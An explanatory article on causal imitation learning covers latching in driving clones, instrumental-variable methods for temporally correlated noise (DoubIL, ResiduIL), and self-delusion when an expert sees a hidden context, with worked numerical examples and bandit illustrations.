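# Sanjiban Choudhury on causal imitation learning: correlated noise and hidden expert context

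## Why imitation learners repeat their own actions

Sanjiban Choudhury is a roboticist at Cornell University who works on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In 2022 he published two papers with Gokul Swamy (the first author), J. Andrew Bagnell and Zhiwei Steven Wu. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* and *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* examine why imitators can fail no matter how many recordings they learn from.

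### Learning to drive from a log

Suppose engineers want a car to learn to stop at traffic lights. A person drives it around town while a computer records the camera image, the speed, and the driver's use of the pedals several times a second. The camera image and speed make up the state, and pressing the brake or the throttle is the action. The engineers want to use this log to learn a policy, which is a rule that takes what the car has observed and gives an action, or a probability for each action.

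The simplest way to get a driving policy is behavioural cloning, which fits a model to predict the driver's recorded action from the recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs only the log. But supervised learning assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and a car breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it faces a view that the human driver never logged, and there it is more likely to err again. This difference between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions lead it into is called covariate shift.

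Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in states the expert visits, and a drive lasts T steps. The first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case every later step is also wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per drive on average, against 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others.

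Their remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first policy is trained on the expert's log. That policy then drives, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the engineers train the next policy on all the data collected so far. Training on trajectories that the learner produces is called on-policy, while cloning, which uses only the expert's trajectories, is off-policy. DAgger reduces the extra cost to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If even the expert could not recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also requires the expert to keep supplying correct actions while the learner drives badly.

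A third family of methods still lets the learner practise, but without consulting the expert again. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied one such method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), to highway driving in a simulator. GAIL trains a classifier to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the classifier mistakes the learner's for the expert's. If the learner drifts to the kerb, the classifier can detect that this is unlike the expert's driving, even though nobody has labelled that state.

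Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still present covariate shift and DAgger as the standard problem and remedy. But covariate shift in general explains only why errors grow, not why engineers kept running into one particular error, in which the learner repeats its own actions.

### Circles, stop signs and red lights

Latching is the error in which a learned policy repeats its previous action whatever the situation. The earliest report that Choudhury and his co-authors cite predicted latching rather than observed it. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues (cited in later papers as Muller et al., 2006), described a 50-centimetre truck that steered around obstacles using two cameras. Its network was trained on 95,000 pairs of images and a human driver's steering angles. It received one pair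 of images at a time and had no memory. Several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but they would also have revealed the current rate of turn. Because people steer smoothly, that rate is an excellent guess at the next steering angle. The team argued that a network with access to successive frames would output whatever turn it was already making: "The robot would simply turn in circles." They left the extra frames out for this reason.

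Kuefler and colleagues saw this effect in policies that controlled acceleration and turn rate (Swamy and colleagues later listed the case under braking). When the inputs included the previous action, the policies relied on it too heavily. The team tried replacing it with random noise early in training, but that was not enough, so they removed it from the inputs.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network at Waymo on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and still worried that it could "cheat" by extrapolating the car's past motion. Such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. In the training data, the car is always slowing down because the human driver has begun to brake. When the network drives, no one brakes first, so the car may not stop. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half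 of the training examples so that the network had to rely on the road scene.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called their version the inertia problem. In nearly every logged frame where a car is waiting at a red light, it is still waiting in the next frame, so their cloned policies associated low speed with no acceleration and had trouble setting off again. The share of simulated drives that failed because the car stayed still rose as they added training data. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem a good deal but didn't eliminate it.

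The clearest measurement of this repetition comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020). When a light turns green, an expert driver's logged actions might be brake, brake, brake, throttle, throttle. A policy that copies the previous action gets all but one of these right, but when it drives, the car never moves. Wen and colleagues expected copying wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the inputs. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks by training a separate model to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the actions of the clone, the policy trained to imitate the expert, were more predictable than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones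 that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward.

### An effect mistaken for a cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explained all this as a failure to tell causes from correlates. They imagine two cars with identical networks. Model A gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the log well. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, but A brakes only when the lamp is already on, because it treats the lamp as a cause of braking when it is an effect. They called this causal misidentification, and its telltale symptom is that more information makes the policy worse.

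Their experiment reproduced the symptom on five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper and three Atari games. One learner received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number printed on the screen. The other received noise instead or, in the Atari games, the plain screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and both learners predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The learner without the previous action approached the expert's performance as demonstrations were added, while the learner with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the learner with the previous action predicted held-out expert actions more accurately than the other learner but played worse.

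They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues. A policy that could see the car's past path predicted the driver's actions better than one that couldn't, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions. The collision counts vary widely, so the increase is more reliable than its size.

The remedy was to find out which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any of them by randomly switching inputs off during training and giving the network a record of which ones were off. Each subset then gives a candidate policy, and choosing among the candidates requires an intervention. This can mean asking the expert about the states where the candidates disagree most, or running the candidates for whole episodes and comparing their total reward.

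*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that comparing rewards closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, whereas GAIL needed about 1,500 on Hopper. Asking the expert beat DAgger on those two tasks with far fewer queries, but was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also depends on inputs that separate cleanly into meaningful factors, and the results got worse when the team scrambled MountainCar's inputs with a rotation. All of these tests used nuisance inputs that the researchers had added.

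### Is there a confounder at all?

P(a | s) is how often the expert took action a among the logged moments in state s. P(a | do(s)) is how often the expert would take action a under an intervention, meaning that someone *placed* the expert in s regardless of what came before. The two can differ when there is a confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the input and the output of the relation being learned.

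In the log, the lamp on its own predicts braking, but the driver wouldn't react if someone else switched it on. So P(brake | lamp) and P(brake | do(lamp)) are different. The pedestrian is the common cause, having made the driver brake a moment ago, which lit the lamp, and making the driver brake now. But model A's camera also shows the pedestrian. Once the state includes the road as well as the lamp, the probability of braking is the same whether we observe that state or place the driver in it.

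Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) made this reply in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a year before the two papers with Swamy. The variable that de Haan and colleagues call a confounder consists of the previous state and action, and the learner observes both. With unlimited data that covers every situation, and a model able to express the expert's policy, cloning recovers that policy. They argued that the remaining problem is covariate shift, which is especially bad here because the learner's last action feeds straight into its next decision.

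A learner with a limited model can end up copying the previous action even when no variable is hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver's action matches the previous one in 980 of 1,000 logged frames, so copying is wrong 2% of the time. The rule "brake if there is a pedestrian" is never wrong, and a learner that detects pedestrians perfectly will prefer it, given enough of the 20 frames where the action changes. But if the learner's pedestrian detector fails in 5% of frames, copying fits the log better, and all of its errors occur when the driver changes pedal.

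Spencer and colleagues sorted imitation problems into three regimes according to how limited the model is and how much of the state space the expert covers. They measured coverage by C, the largest ratio, across states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The last column gives the expected number of mistakes for the earlier drive, with ε = 0.001, T = 100 and, in the middle row, C = 10.

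| Regime | Can the model express the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learner will? | What the learner needs | Worst case for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Enough data settles it | More data, a richer model | ε can fall to 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely (C is finite) | The log and a simulator | CTε = 1 |
| Hard | No | No (C is infinite) | An expert who answers questions | T²ε = 10 |

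They proposed a family of algorithms called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how much more often it reaches each state than the expert did, gives the expert's logged examples from that state proportionally more weight, and refits the policy. The number of extra mistakes is then at most T(ε + γ), where ε is the reweighted training error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With perfect ratios, this bound is 0.1 in the example, which matches DAgger without querying the expert again.

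Their own experiments support their explanation of the problem more than they support ALICE, their proposed fix. On seven common control benchmarks, with 25 expert trajectories each, plain cloning mostly came close to the expert. It scored 5,349 points to the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, though only 3,353 to 4,186 on the four-legged Ant. Choudhury and his colleagues got reasonable results from cloning where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor ones, because they used better optimisation and different models. The benchmarks were therefore mostly in the easy regime, which left ALICE little room to improve on cloning.

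Spencer and colleagues seem right about the definition, although the looser usage survived. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) still wrote of "observed confounders" in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. The two camps were closer than their vocabulary suggests, since de Haan and colleagues had themselves presented misidentification as an effect of the shift between training and deployment. Their practical disagreement is over whether to search for the true causes or correct for the shift directly. Spencer and colleagues objected that the causal search needs an expert on call. Only one of its two modes does, but the other needs a reward score, which an imitation learner usually doesn't have.

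The driving cases are harder to settle. The stalling that Codevilla and colleagues reported got worse with more data, which doesn't look like the easy regime. They suspected that the extra hours added little variety. Missing information is another possible cause. Their demonstrations came from a driving program with privileged information about the scene, while the learner had one camera image, its speed and a navigation command, so it did not see everything the expert used.

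### Two variables the log leaves out

Spencer and colleagues had conceded that cloning can fail even with infinite data if an unobserved variable really confounds state and action. The two 2022 papers start from this case, each with a different hidden variable.

In the first case, the hidden variable is noise that the expert did not intend. Suppose a quadcopter pilot tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft's actual heading to the left, so the craft drifts left, and the same wind is still pushing when the log records the next heading. In the log, being on the left is therefore associated with heading further left. If the pilot were instead placed at that same spot by hand, the position would carry no information about the wind, and on average the pilot would not choose to go further left. P(a | s) and P(a | do(s)) therefore differ, and more data only gives a more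 precise estimate of P(a | s), when the clone needs P(a | do(s)). A clone that reproduces the swerve and then flies in real wind ends up further off course than the pilot did.

Swamy and colleagues call this temporally correlated noise, meaning a disturbance that affects several successive actions. Querying the expert, as DAgger does, would reveal the intended action directly. Their method uses only the log and treats past states as instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics.

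In the second paper, the expert knows something the learner does not. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, gives the example of a stop sign that the human driver sees but the car's sensors miss. Swamy and colleagues use "context" for such a fact when it stays fixed for the whole episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) put hidden variables that the expert observes and those it doesn't into one framework. The pilot's wind is the special case where the expert-observable part is zero.

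The wind should not influence the learned policy, but the stop sign must, perhaps through the other cars, which are all slowing down. To notice this, the learner has to look back over the episode, which includes its own past actions.

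## Removing correlated noise with past states

To model the wind on the quadcopter's flight, Swamy and colleagues give every step t its own random push, uₜ, which averages zero and disturbs two actions, the one at step t and the next one. The recorded action is then

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where π_E is the expert's policy and π_E(sₜ) is the action the pilot intended. The push uₜ₋₁ also disturbed the previous action, which brought the craft to its present position, so uₜ₋₁ is present in both sₜ and aₜ. A car with sticky brakes has the same structure, as does a shop whose prices combine the manager's chosen margin with a persistent raw-materials cost.

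An invented example, for illustration only, shows how much harm this can do. Let s be the craft's distance to the left of its intended line, and let each action move it directly. The pilot means to undo 40% of the offset at every step, and the pushes are independent with variance 1:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ, with aₜ = −0.4sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

Over a long flight, the variance of the position settles at 5. The covariance between position and recorded action is −0.4 × 5 + 1 = −1, where the +1 comes from the shared push. Cloning therefore learns a slope of −1/5 = −0.2, half the pilot's correction, however long the log is. In this wind, a policy that corrects a fraction k of the offset has a position variance of 2/k, so the clone's variance is 10, twice the pilot's.

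### The previous state as an instrument

Economists have a standard remedy for this kind of problem. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, explain it with airfares. High demand raises both ticket prices and sales, so a naive regression suggests that more expensive tickets sell better. But fuel costs also affect ticket prices, independently of demand. Comparing sales when fuel is cheap and when it is expensive shows how customers respond to the price itself.

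Fuel cost is an instrument here. To be an instrument for the effect of an input on an output, a variable must be independent of the confounder, must influence the input, and must affect the output only through the input. For the windy flight, the input is sₜ, the output is aₜ and the confounder is uₜ₋₁. The proposed instrument is the previous state, sₜ₋₁:

- **Independence.** The craft reached sₜ₋₁ before the push uₜ₋₁ happened, and the earlier pushes that took it there reveal nothing about uₜ₋₁.
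- **Relevance.** Where the craft was a moment ago strongly affects where it is now.
- **Exclusion.** The pilot responds only to the current state, so the earlier position affects aₜ only by way of sₜ.

Swamy's claim that "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free" is slightly overstated. Time order guarantees that later noise cannot cause an earlier state, but independence also requires that pushes at different steps be unrelated. Exclusion fails if the pilot reacts to something in the past that the recorded state leaves out, such as how fast the craft has been drifting. As Hartford and colleagues note, researchers can use data to check whether an instrument is relevant, but they usually have to assume the other two conditions.

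If the conditions hold, a short derivation gives the learner something to aim for. Subtracting the intended action from the recorded one leaves only noise: aₜ − π_E(sₜ) = uₜ + uₜ₋₁. Now take all the moments in the log when the craft had been at one particular position a step earlier. That position carries no information about either push, so the noise averages zero across these moments. For every value of sₜ₋₁,

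E[aₜ − π_E(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0

Cloning fits a policy whose average error is zero given the *current* state. The expert's own policy does not meet this condition because sₜ contains uₜ₋₁.

The derivation assumes that the noise is added to the intended action. Without this assumption, the log only determines upper and lower bounds on the expert's policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a related approach to confounded imitation makes a weaker assumption.

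In the example, the new condition gives a slope equal to the covariance of aₜ with sₜ₋₁ divided by the covariance of sₜ with sₜ₋₁. The slope is −1.6/4 = −0.4, the pilot's true correction.

Comparing the two estimates tests for correlated noise. The clone's action minus the instrument's is −0.2s − (−0.4s) = 0.2s, which is the expected value of uₜ₋₁ when the craft is at s. Swamy and colleagues prove that this gap equals the expected confounder in general (their Lemma 6.1). If the two policies differ greatly on a large dataset, correlated noise is likely, and it is strongest in the states where they differ most. But a badly fitted network or an invalid instrument can also produce a gap.

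### DoubIL: redrawing the state

The first of the two algorithms, DoubIL, adapts the method of Hartford and colleagues and needs a simulator. It has three steps:

1. Clone the expert in the ordinary way. The result is biased as a guide to the expert's intentions, but it correctly describes which actions the log contains in each state.
2. Start the simulator at a recorded state sₜ₋₁, draw an action from the clone, and let the simulator produce a new next state, s̃ₜ.
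3. Pair s̃ₜ with the recorded action aₜ, and train a second policy on these pairs.

One could learn to predict the next state directly, without using the simulator, but cloning usually needs less data because an action typically has fewer dimensions than a state.

The redrawn state contains fresh noise, so it no longer shares uₜ₋₁ with the recorded action. Algorithm 1 in the paper redraws the state once for each record and then minimises the ordinary squared error, (aₜ − π(s̃ₜ))². Swamy and colleagues argue that this recovers the expert because the redrawn state and the recorded action have no noise in common.

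In the example it doesn't, and the slope comes out at −0.256, only a little better than the clone's −0.2. This is because the pilot reacted to the craft's real position, while s̃ₜ is only a position where it might have been. The redrawn positions have a variance of 5, of which 3.2 comes from sₜ₋₁ and 1.8 from fresh noise that the pilot never responded to. Ordinary regression therefore shrinks the slope to −0.4 × 3.2/5 = −0.256.

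To fix this, the learner should average the policy's output over many redraws for each sₜ₋₁, then square the difference between that average and the recorded action. The redrawn position averages 0.8sₜ₋₁ and the recorded action averages −0.32sₜ₋₁, so the slope is −0.32/0.8 = −0.4.

Appendix B of the paper describes a loss that does this. It takes two independent sets of redraws from the same past state, computes the policy's average error in each, and multiplies the two averages, holding the first fixed while computing the gradient. Two sets are necessary because the gradient of a squared average is a product of two averages. Hartford and colleagues had shown that using the same draw in both introduces a covariance that generally makes the gradient wrong. The experiments used four redraws for each average, or eight for the Ant robot, so the reported results should come from the correct loss.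 But the single-redraw algorithm is still in the final conference version, and anyone who implements it as written will get a policy that corrects too weakly.

GAIL has the learner practise in a simulator until its trajectories match the expert's, but here that would rule out the correct policy because the simulator has no wind. Without wind, the true expert policy would fly almost straight, whereas the demonstrations swerve.

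### ResiduIL: a game between two networks

ResiduIL needs only the log. One network is the policy, π. The other, f, sees the previous state and tries to predict the error the policy is about to make. They play a game over the quantity

E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

which f tries to make large and π tries to make small. For a fixed policy, the best f is the policy's average error given the previous state. Putting that f back into the formula leaves the square of the average error, averaged over past states. The policy therefore does best when nothing in the previous state helps to predict its mistakes, which is the condition derived above.

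The clone's error averages zero given the current position, so ordinary training has nothing left to correct. Given the *previous* position, however, it averages −0.16sₜ₋₁, because the recorded actions steer back towards the line harder than the clone does. The second network can learn this pattern, and the policy can remove it only by moving its slope to −0.4.

The algorithm trains on recorded triples (sₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ). It computes the gradients for both π and f, then updates π to lower the objective and f to raise it. Each update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, a variant of gradient descent suited to finding the equilibrium of such a game. The algorithm doesn't need to redraw samples, so it avoids the double-sampling problem.

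### From error to lost reward

Swamy and colleagues also bound how much reward the learner can lose compared with the expert. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, and that the learner faces the same kind of noise as the expert did. Then the loss over an episode is at most

c · κ · ε · T²

ε is the error that training leaves behind. It is the root mean square, over past states, of the policy's average error given the past state.

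κ, the measure of ill-posedness, converts this into the error that matters, which is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's intended one. It is the largest ratio of the second error to the first that any policy under consideration can have. If the previous state determined the current one's contribution perfectly, κ would be 1. If the previous state says little about the current one, a policy can be badly wrong in ways that cancel out in the averages, and κ is large. For straight-line policies in the example, κ is 1.25.

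c describes how far the noise blurs the difference between two actions. If two intended actions are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between their noisy versions (the largest difference in the probability of any outcome) is at most c·d. For standard normal noise, c = 1/2 is enough. More widely spread noise gives a smaller c.

As in cloning, the T² arises because mistakes can compound. The instrument removes the bias that the noise caused, but not this compounding. With c = 1/2, κ = 1.25, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 62.5, while total reward ranges from −100 to 100. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how a particular policy will perform.

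If the wind changes after training, the learner may do better or worse than the demonstrations. A policy with ε = 0 would still match the expert flying in the new wind, as long as the log covers the states the learner then reaches.

### Landers, cheetahs and ants

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In LunarLander, a small craft has to land on a pad. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with two and four legs. For each task, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning and corrupted its actions with fresh Gaussian noise plus the noise from the previous step, as in the model. The standard deviation was 0.5 for LunarLander, 2 for Ant and 3 for HalfCheetah. They simplified LunarLander by fixing the shape of the ground and removing the craft's legs, whose joints have a state that the log doesn't record.

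Swamy and colleagues trained each method on 10 to 50 expert trajectories and repeated every experiment four times. On LunarLander, both DoubIL and ResiduIL matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did, especially with few trajectories. They also did better on the states the expert visits without noise, although the theory gives no simple guarantee there. The researchers mapped the gap between the cloned and instrumental policies and found the strongest confounding near the centre of the lander's flight area.

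On HalfCheetah and Ant, the team also measured total reward. Both methods beat cloning on every measure, with and without noise at test time, and nearly matched the expert under noise once they had enough data. The noise was severe enough that even the expert's total reward was far below zero on both robots, so matching the expert means doing as well as anyone could expect under those conditions.

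These results are good evidence that the algorithms work when the noise has the assumed form. They are much weaker evidence that such noise explains the latching in the driving studies, because the researchers added all the noise themselves and none of the three tasks used human recordings.

### When the wind lasts longer

A real gust may well disturb more than two successive actions. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*. If a gust affects three actions, it has already influenced the previous state by the time it disturbs the current action, so the previous state is no longer independent of the confounder. When they changed the demonstrations in this way, DoubIL and ResiduIL performed substantially worse.

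The 2022 paper had already described this problem and proposed using a state from further back as the instrument. The table extends the example to show the benefits and drawbacks of this. It gives the learned slope, whose true value is −0.4, and, where the instrument is valid, κ.

| What the learner conditions on | Each push affects two actions | Each push affects three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Current state (cloning) | −0.20 | −0.13 |
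| State one step back | −0.40 (κ = 1.25) | −0.28 |
| State two steps back | −0.40 (κ = 2.08) | −0.40 (κ = 1.59) |

With three-action noise, using the previous state removes only part of the bias. The detection test also underestimates the expected disturbance, giving about 0.15s instead of 0.27s. Using the state one step earlier fixes both problems. But an older state predicts the current one less well, so κ rises and the same training error permits a larger loss. Going back further than necessary has the same drawback, as the first column of figures shows.

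Swamy and colleagues measured this drawback on a simple linear system, a brick sliding on a frozen lake. They simulated 1,000 runs of 200 steps and added up the noise from the last H steps. As H approached 15, their upper bound on κ rose into the hundreds. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* later proved that κ never falls as the instrument moves further into the past.

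Long-lasting disturbances are plausible in practice. In their conference talk, Swamy and colleagues quoted a 2003 helicopter project whose engineers held out 16-second windows of flight data because nearby samples tended to be correlated. If wind accounts for even part of that correlation, two control steps is far too short.

So the objection is mainly that the user has to know how long persistent noise lasts for the method to handle it. Zeng and colleagues offer a way to find this out from the log. Their procedure takes a candidate past state and fits a function of the current state whose error averages zero given that candidate. It then checks whether the error is fully *independent* of the candidate. If the candidate is a valid instrument, the error is pure noise and passes the check. If the candidate is invalid, the error still averages zero, but something else about it, such as its spread,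 may vary with the candidate. The search starts one step back and accepts the first state that passes.

The experiments used the same three tasks, with noise that affected three to seven steps and came from seven kinds of distribution. The procedure eventually picked a valid state more than 80% of the time on LunarLander and about 90% of the time on the two robots, and the resulting policies beat cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. The simulator-based learner, though, is again written with the ordinary squared error on single redraws. The researchers also acknowledge that performance may degrade if the noise acts differently over time.

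Zeng and colleagues prove that if the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes the test, valid or not. Fitting the function makes the error uncorrelated with the candidate, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. In the three-action example with Gaussian pushes, the search would accept the previous state and return a slope of −0.28. The test can work if the relevant noise is non-Gaussian or, under a further technical condition, if the system is nonlinear. The simulated robots are nonlinear, which is why the test still worked on them with Gaussian noise.

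The proof applies to a test that evaluates each candidate separately. Comparing candidates would still help in the example, because the states two and three steps back both give −0.4 while the first candidate gives −0.28, which shows that the first candidate is invalid.

Neither approach helps with an influence that lasts the whole episode, because every earlier state reflects it. *What Would the Expert do(·)?*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, proposed past states as a remedy both for persistent disturbances and for experts who respond to a factor the learner cannot see. If that factor is fixed from the start, like the contexts in the second 2022 paper, no past state is independent of it.

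## When the expert sees what the learner cannot

A fixed context affects every state, so past states cannot serve as instruments. For the same reason, the states contain evidence about the context, like the slowing traffic in Swamy's stop-sign example. To use this evidence, the policy needs the history, which is all the states and actions of the episode so far.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the formal setting, with websites in mind. Visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device, and none of these changes during a visit. In a contextual Markov decision process, each context c has its own transition probabilities and rewards, but all contexts share the same states and actions. Hallak and colleagues wanted to maximise reward. In the second 2022 paper, Swamy and colleagues added an expert who sees c and a learner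 who sees only the history hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ).

They kept c fixed so that the learner could gather evidence about it over time. If c changed at every step and affected only one state, the learner could never refine its estimate. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* later allowed the expert's private information to vary within an episode and obtained the 2022 guarantees as a special case.

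Engineers kept getting policies that latch when they tried the obvious next step, cloning the expert with a model that takes the whole history as input.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A clone with access to history learns to predict the expert's next action from the *expert's* earlier states and actions. Those earlier actions are strong evidence about the context because the expert could see it. If the expert braked a moment ago, there was probably something to brake for.

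When the clone drives, the history contains its own actions instead. At the start of an episode, the clone has no information about the context, so it has to guess. The guess then becomes part of the history, and the clone treats it as if an expert had chosen it. More data doesn't help, since the clone's predictions may already be correct for histories that an expert produced.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, called this self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which is which, so the box opened in the recordings always contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings has no information about which box holds the prize and picks one at random. If it then conditions on that action as though the expert had taken it, it assigns probability one to the prize being in the box it picked,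 when the correct probability is still one half.

They imagined the same thing happening to a fast-food chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu. It later repeats the claim despite the customer's corrections, because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, do(a), which reveal nothing about the context except through their effects. Swamy and colleagues express the difference as two posteriors, that is, two probabilities for each context given the history:

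off-policy: p(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) × ∏ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) × T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

on-policy: p(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) × ∏ T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the context before the episode starts, and T is the probability of the next state. The products run over all the steps so far. The only difference is the factor π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. It belongs in the calculation only if the expert, rather than the learner, acted.

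### A bandit with five arms

To see how much that factor matters, Swamy and colleagues adapted a bandit problem from Ortega and colleagues. A bandit is a row of levers, called arms, like those on slot machines. In each episode one of the K arms is correct, and only the expert knows which. The expert pulls it with probability 1 − ε_exp and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. Each pull gives a plus or minus indicating whether the arm was correct, but this feedback is wrong with probability ε_obs.

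With five arms and both error rates at 10%, the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time. Suppose the learner first pulls a wrong arm and gets a minus. A minus is nine times as likely if the arm is wrong as if it is correct, so the on-policy learner's probability for that arm falls from 20% to 0.1/(0.1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 2.7%. The off-policy learner also counts the pull itself as evidence. An expert would be 36 times as likely to pull the arm if it were correct (0.9/0.025), which outweighs the bad feedback and raises the learner's probability for the arm to 50%.

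Further failures make the off-policy learner more confident:

| Failed pulls of the same wrong arm | Off-policy probability that it is correct | On-policy probability that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.03% |

The off-policy learner gives up a wrong arm only if feedback against the arm accumulates faster than the evidence from repeated pulls. Each repeated pull shifts its belief towards the arm by log 36 (natural log), about 3.58, whatever the feedback. If the arm is wrong, a minus shifts the belief back by log 9, about 2.20. But one time in ten the feedback is a misleading plus, which shifts it towards the arm by the same amount, so the average shift back is only 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76. The learner therefore becomes more and more certain of the wrong arm. With a feedback error of 1%, the average shift back is 4.50 and the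 learner gives the arm up.

The two pushes balance at a feedback error of about 2.3%. Because the difference between them adds up over thousands of pulls, a small change in the error rate near this point determines whether the learner eventually recovers. This calculation is only illustrative because it ignores the occasional pulls of other arms.

It also suggests that an unreliable expert is safer to clone. If the expert errs half the time, each repeated pull contributes only log 4, about 1.39, and the off-policy learner can tolerate a feedback error of about 13%. Swamy and colleagues found the same tendency and linked it to the coverage ratio of Spencer and colleagues, since an unreliable expert produces more of the histories the learner will produce.

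Swamy and colleagues ran their own experiment with five arms, 2,000 steps and 100 trials, over a range of both error rates. The learners calculated one posterior or the other instead of training a network, and chose arms as the expert would under it, with some extra random pulls for exploration. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every feedback error rate except exactly 50%, where feedback carries no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some combinations of error rates and failed at others, with sharp boundaries between them. With a feedback error of 30% and an expert error of 20%, it settled on its first arm and was right in about one episode in five, which is chance. The pushes in that case are 2.77 and 0.34, so this result is expected.

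In the original version by Ortega and colleagues, the expert chose the best arm 60% of the time. That arm paid out with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. They showed three runs of twenty rounds for each kind of learner. When the learner conditioned on its own actions, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its actions as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm.

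### Training on the learner's own histories

In a realistic task nobody can write down these posteriors, but a network can learn to behave as if it were using the right one. In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert, who sees the context, labels each step with the right action. The learner chose its past actions without seeing the context, so in this training data those actions provide no information about the context beyond what their consequences reveal. A model that predicts the expert's labels well will therefore use past actions only to interpret what followed them.

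Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The learner samples an action, which goes into its history, and the expert then reveals the ideal action. Training penalises the learner for giving the ideal action a low probability, whichever action it took.

They acknowledge the similarity to DAgger but give a different reason for involving the expert. Ordinarily, DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. With a hidden context, training on expert histories leaves a bias no matter how good the model is or how much data it has. The bias may still be negligible if the observations quickly reveal the context.

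GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's trajectories from the expert's, so it can detect latching without querying the expert. A competent expert almost never pulls the same arm ten times while getting nine minuses. If the learner does so regularly, the classifier can tell the two apart.

### Guarantees for long episodes

A learner that has to guess at first cannot be expected to match the expert's total reward. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask whether its reward per step eventually catches up. They define the average imitation gap as

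AIG(π, T) = (expert's expected total reward − learner's expected total reward) / T

If the learner wastes ten steps at a cost of 1 each and then acts like the expert, the average gap per step is 0.1 for an episode of 100 steps and 0.01 for one of 1,000.

The gap vanishes only if the problem is asymptotically realizable. This means that a long enough history can replace the hidden context when evaluating actions, and that the learner has access to some policy whose mismatch with the expert shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. Ordinary realizability is stricter because it requires a policy that matches the expert from the first step.

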